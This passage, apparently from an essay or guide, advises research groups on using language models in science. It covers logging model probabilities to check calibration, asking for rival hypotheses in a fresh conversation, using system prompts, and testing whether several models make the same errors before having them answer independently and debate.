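A research group can start by recording, before each experiment, the model's probability for every hypothesis, its own members' estimates, the prompt and the exact model version. If claims the model put at 80% turn out to be true only 60% of the time, the group can treat the model's next 80% as 60%. Checking this takes many results, so groups in the same field would benefit from pooling their records. Even a short record is useful because it shows when a group has kept its favourite hypothesis at the same probability through several unfavourable results.

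The group can also ask the model for rival explanations, explicitly including the possibility that there is no effect, preferably in a fresh conversation that doesn't reveal which explanation the group favours. The model can then predict the result of the next experiment under each explanation, and the group can look for an experiment for which the predictions differ. Calibrated probabilities can help to choose that experiment, as the test on biological data showed. Judging by the prompts that Willison reproduced, it may also help to tell the model to attempt an approach even if it predicts that the attempt will fail. Even a small shift of effort to a rival can help a lot. If just ten of the 100 laboratories moved from the leading hypothesis to the rival, the field's chance of success would rise from 60% to 75%.

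Standing instructions, such as a system prompt that applies to a whole conversation, may be a good place for such requests. *Defining AI Truth-Seeking by What It Is Not* reports that system prompt design was the only remedy it found that worked reliably across different kinds of failure.

Using several models helps only if they make different mistakes, and models from different companies may still make the same ones. A research group can check this by giving the models questions from its own field with known answers. If two models are each wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on about 4% of questions. If both are wrong on the same 15% of questions, the second model adds little. Torres describes MoltJournal, a preprint server for AI agents that draws its reviewers from different model families where possible.

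The models should answer separately before they see each other's answers, since agreement in Shao's experiment was much better evidence when the agents had not read each other's messages. Researchers can then have the models debate, and run code or a calculation wherever that would settle a point. If the models' answers still differ on what an experiment would show, that experiment may be a good one to run next.
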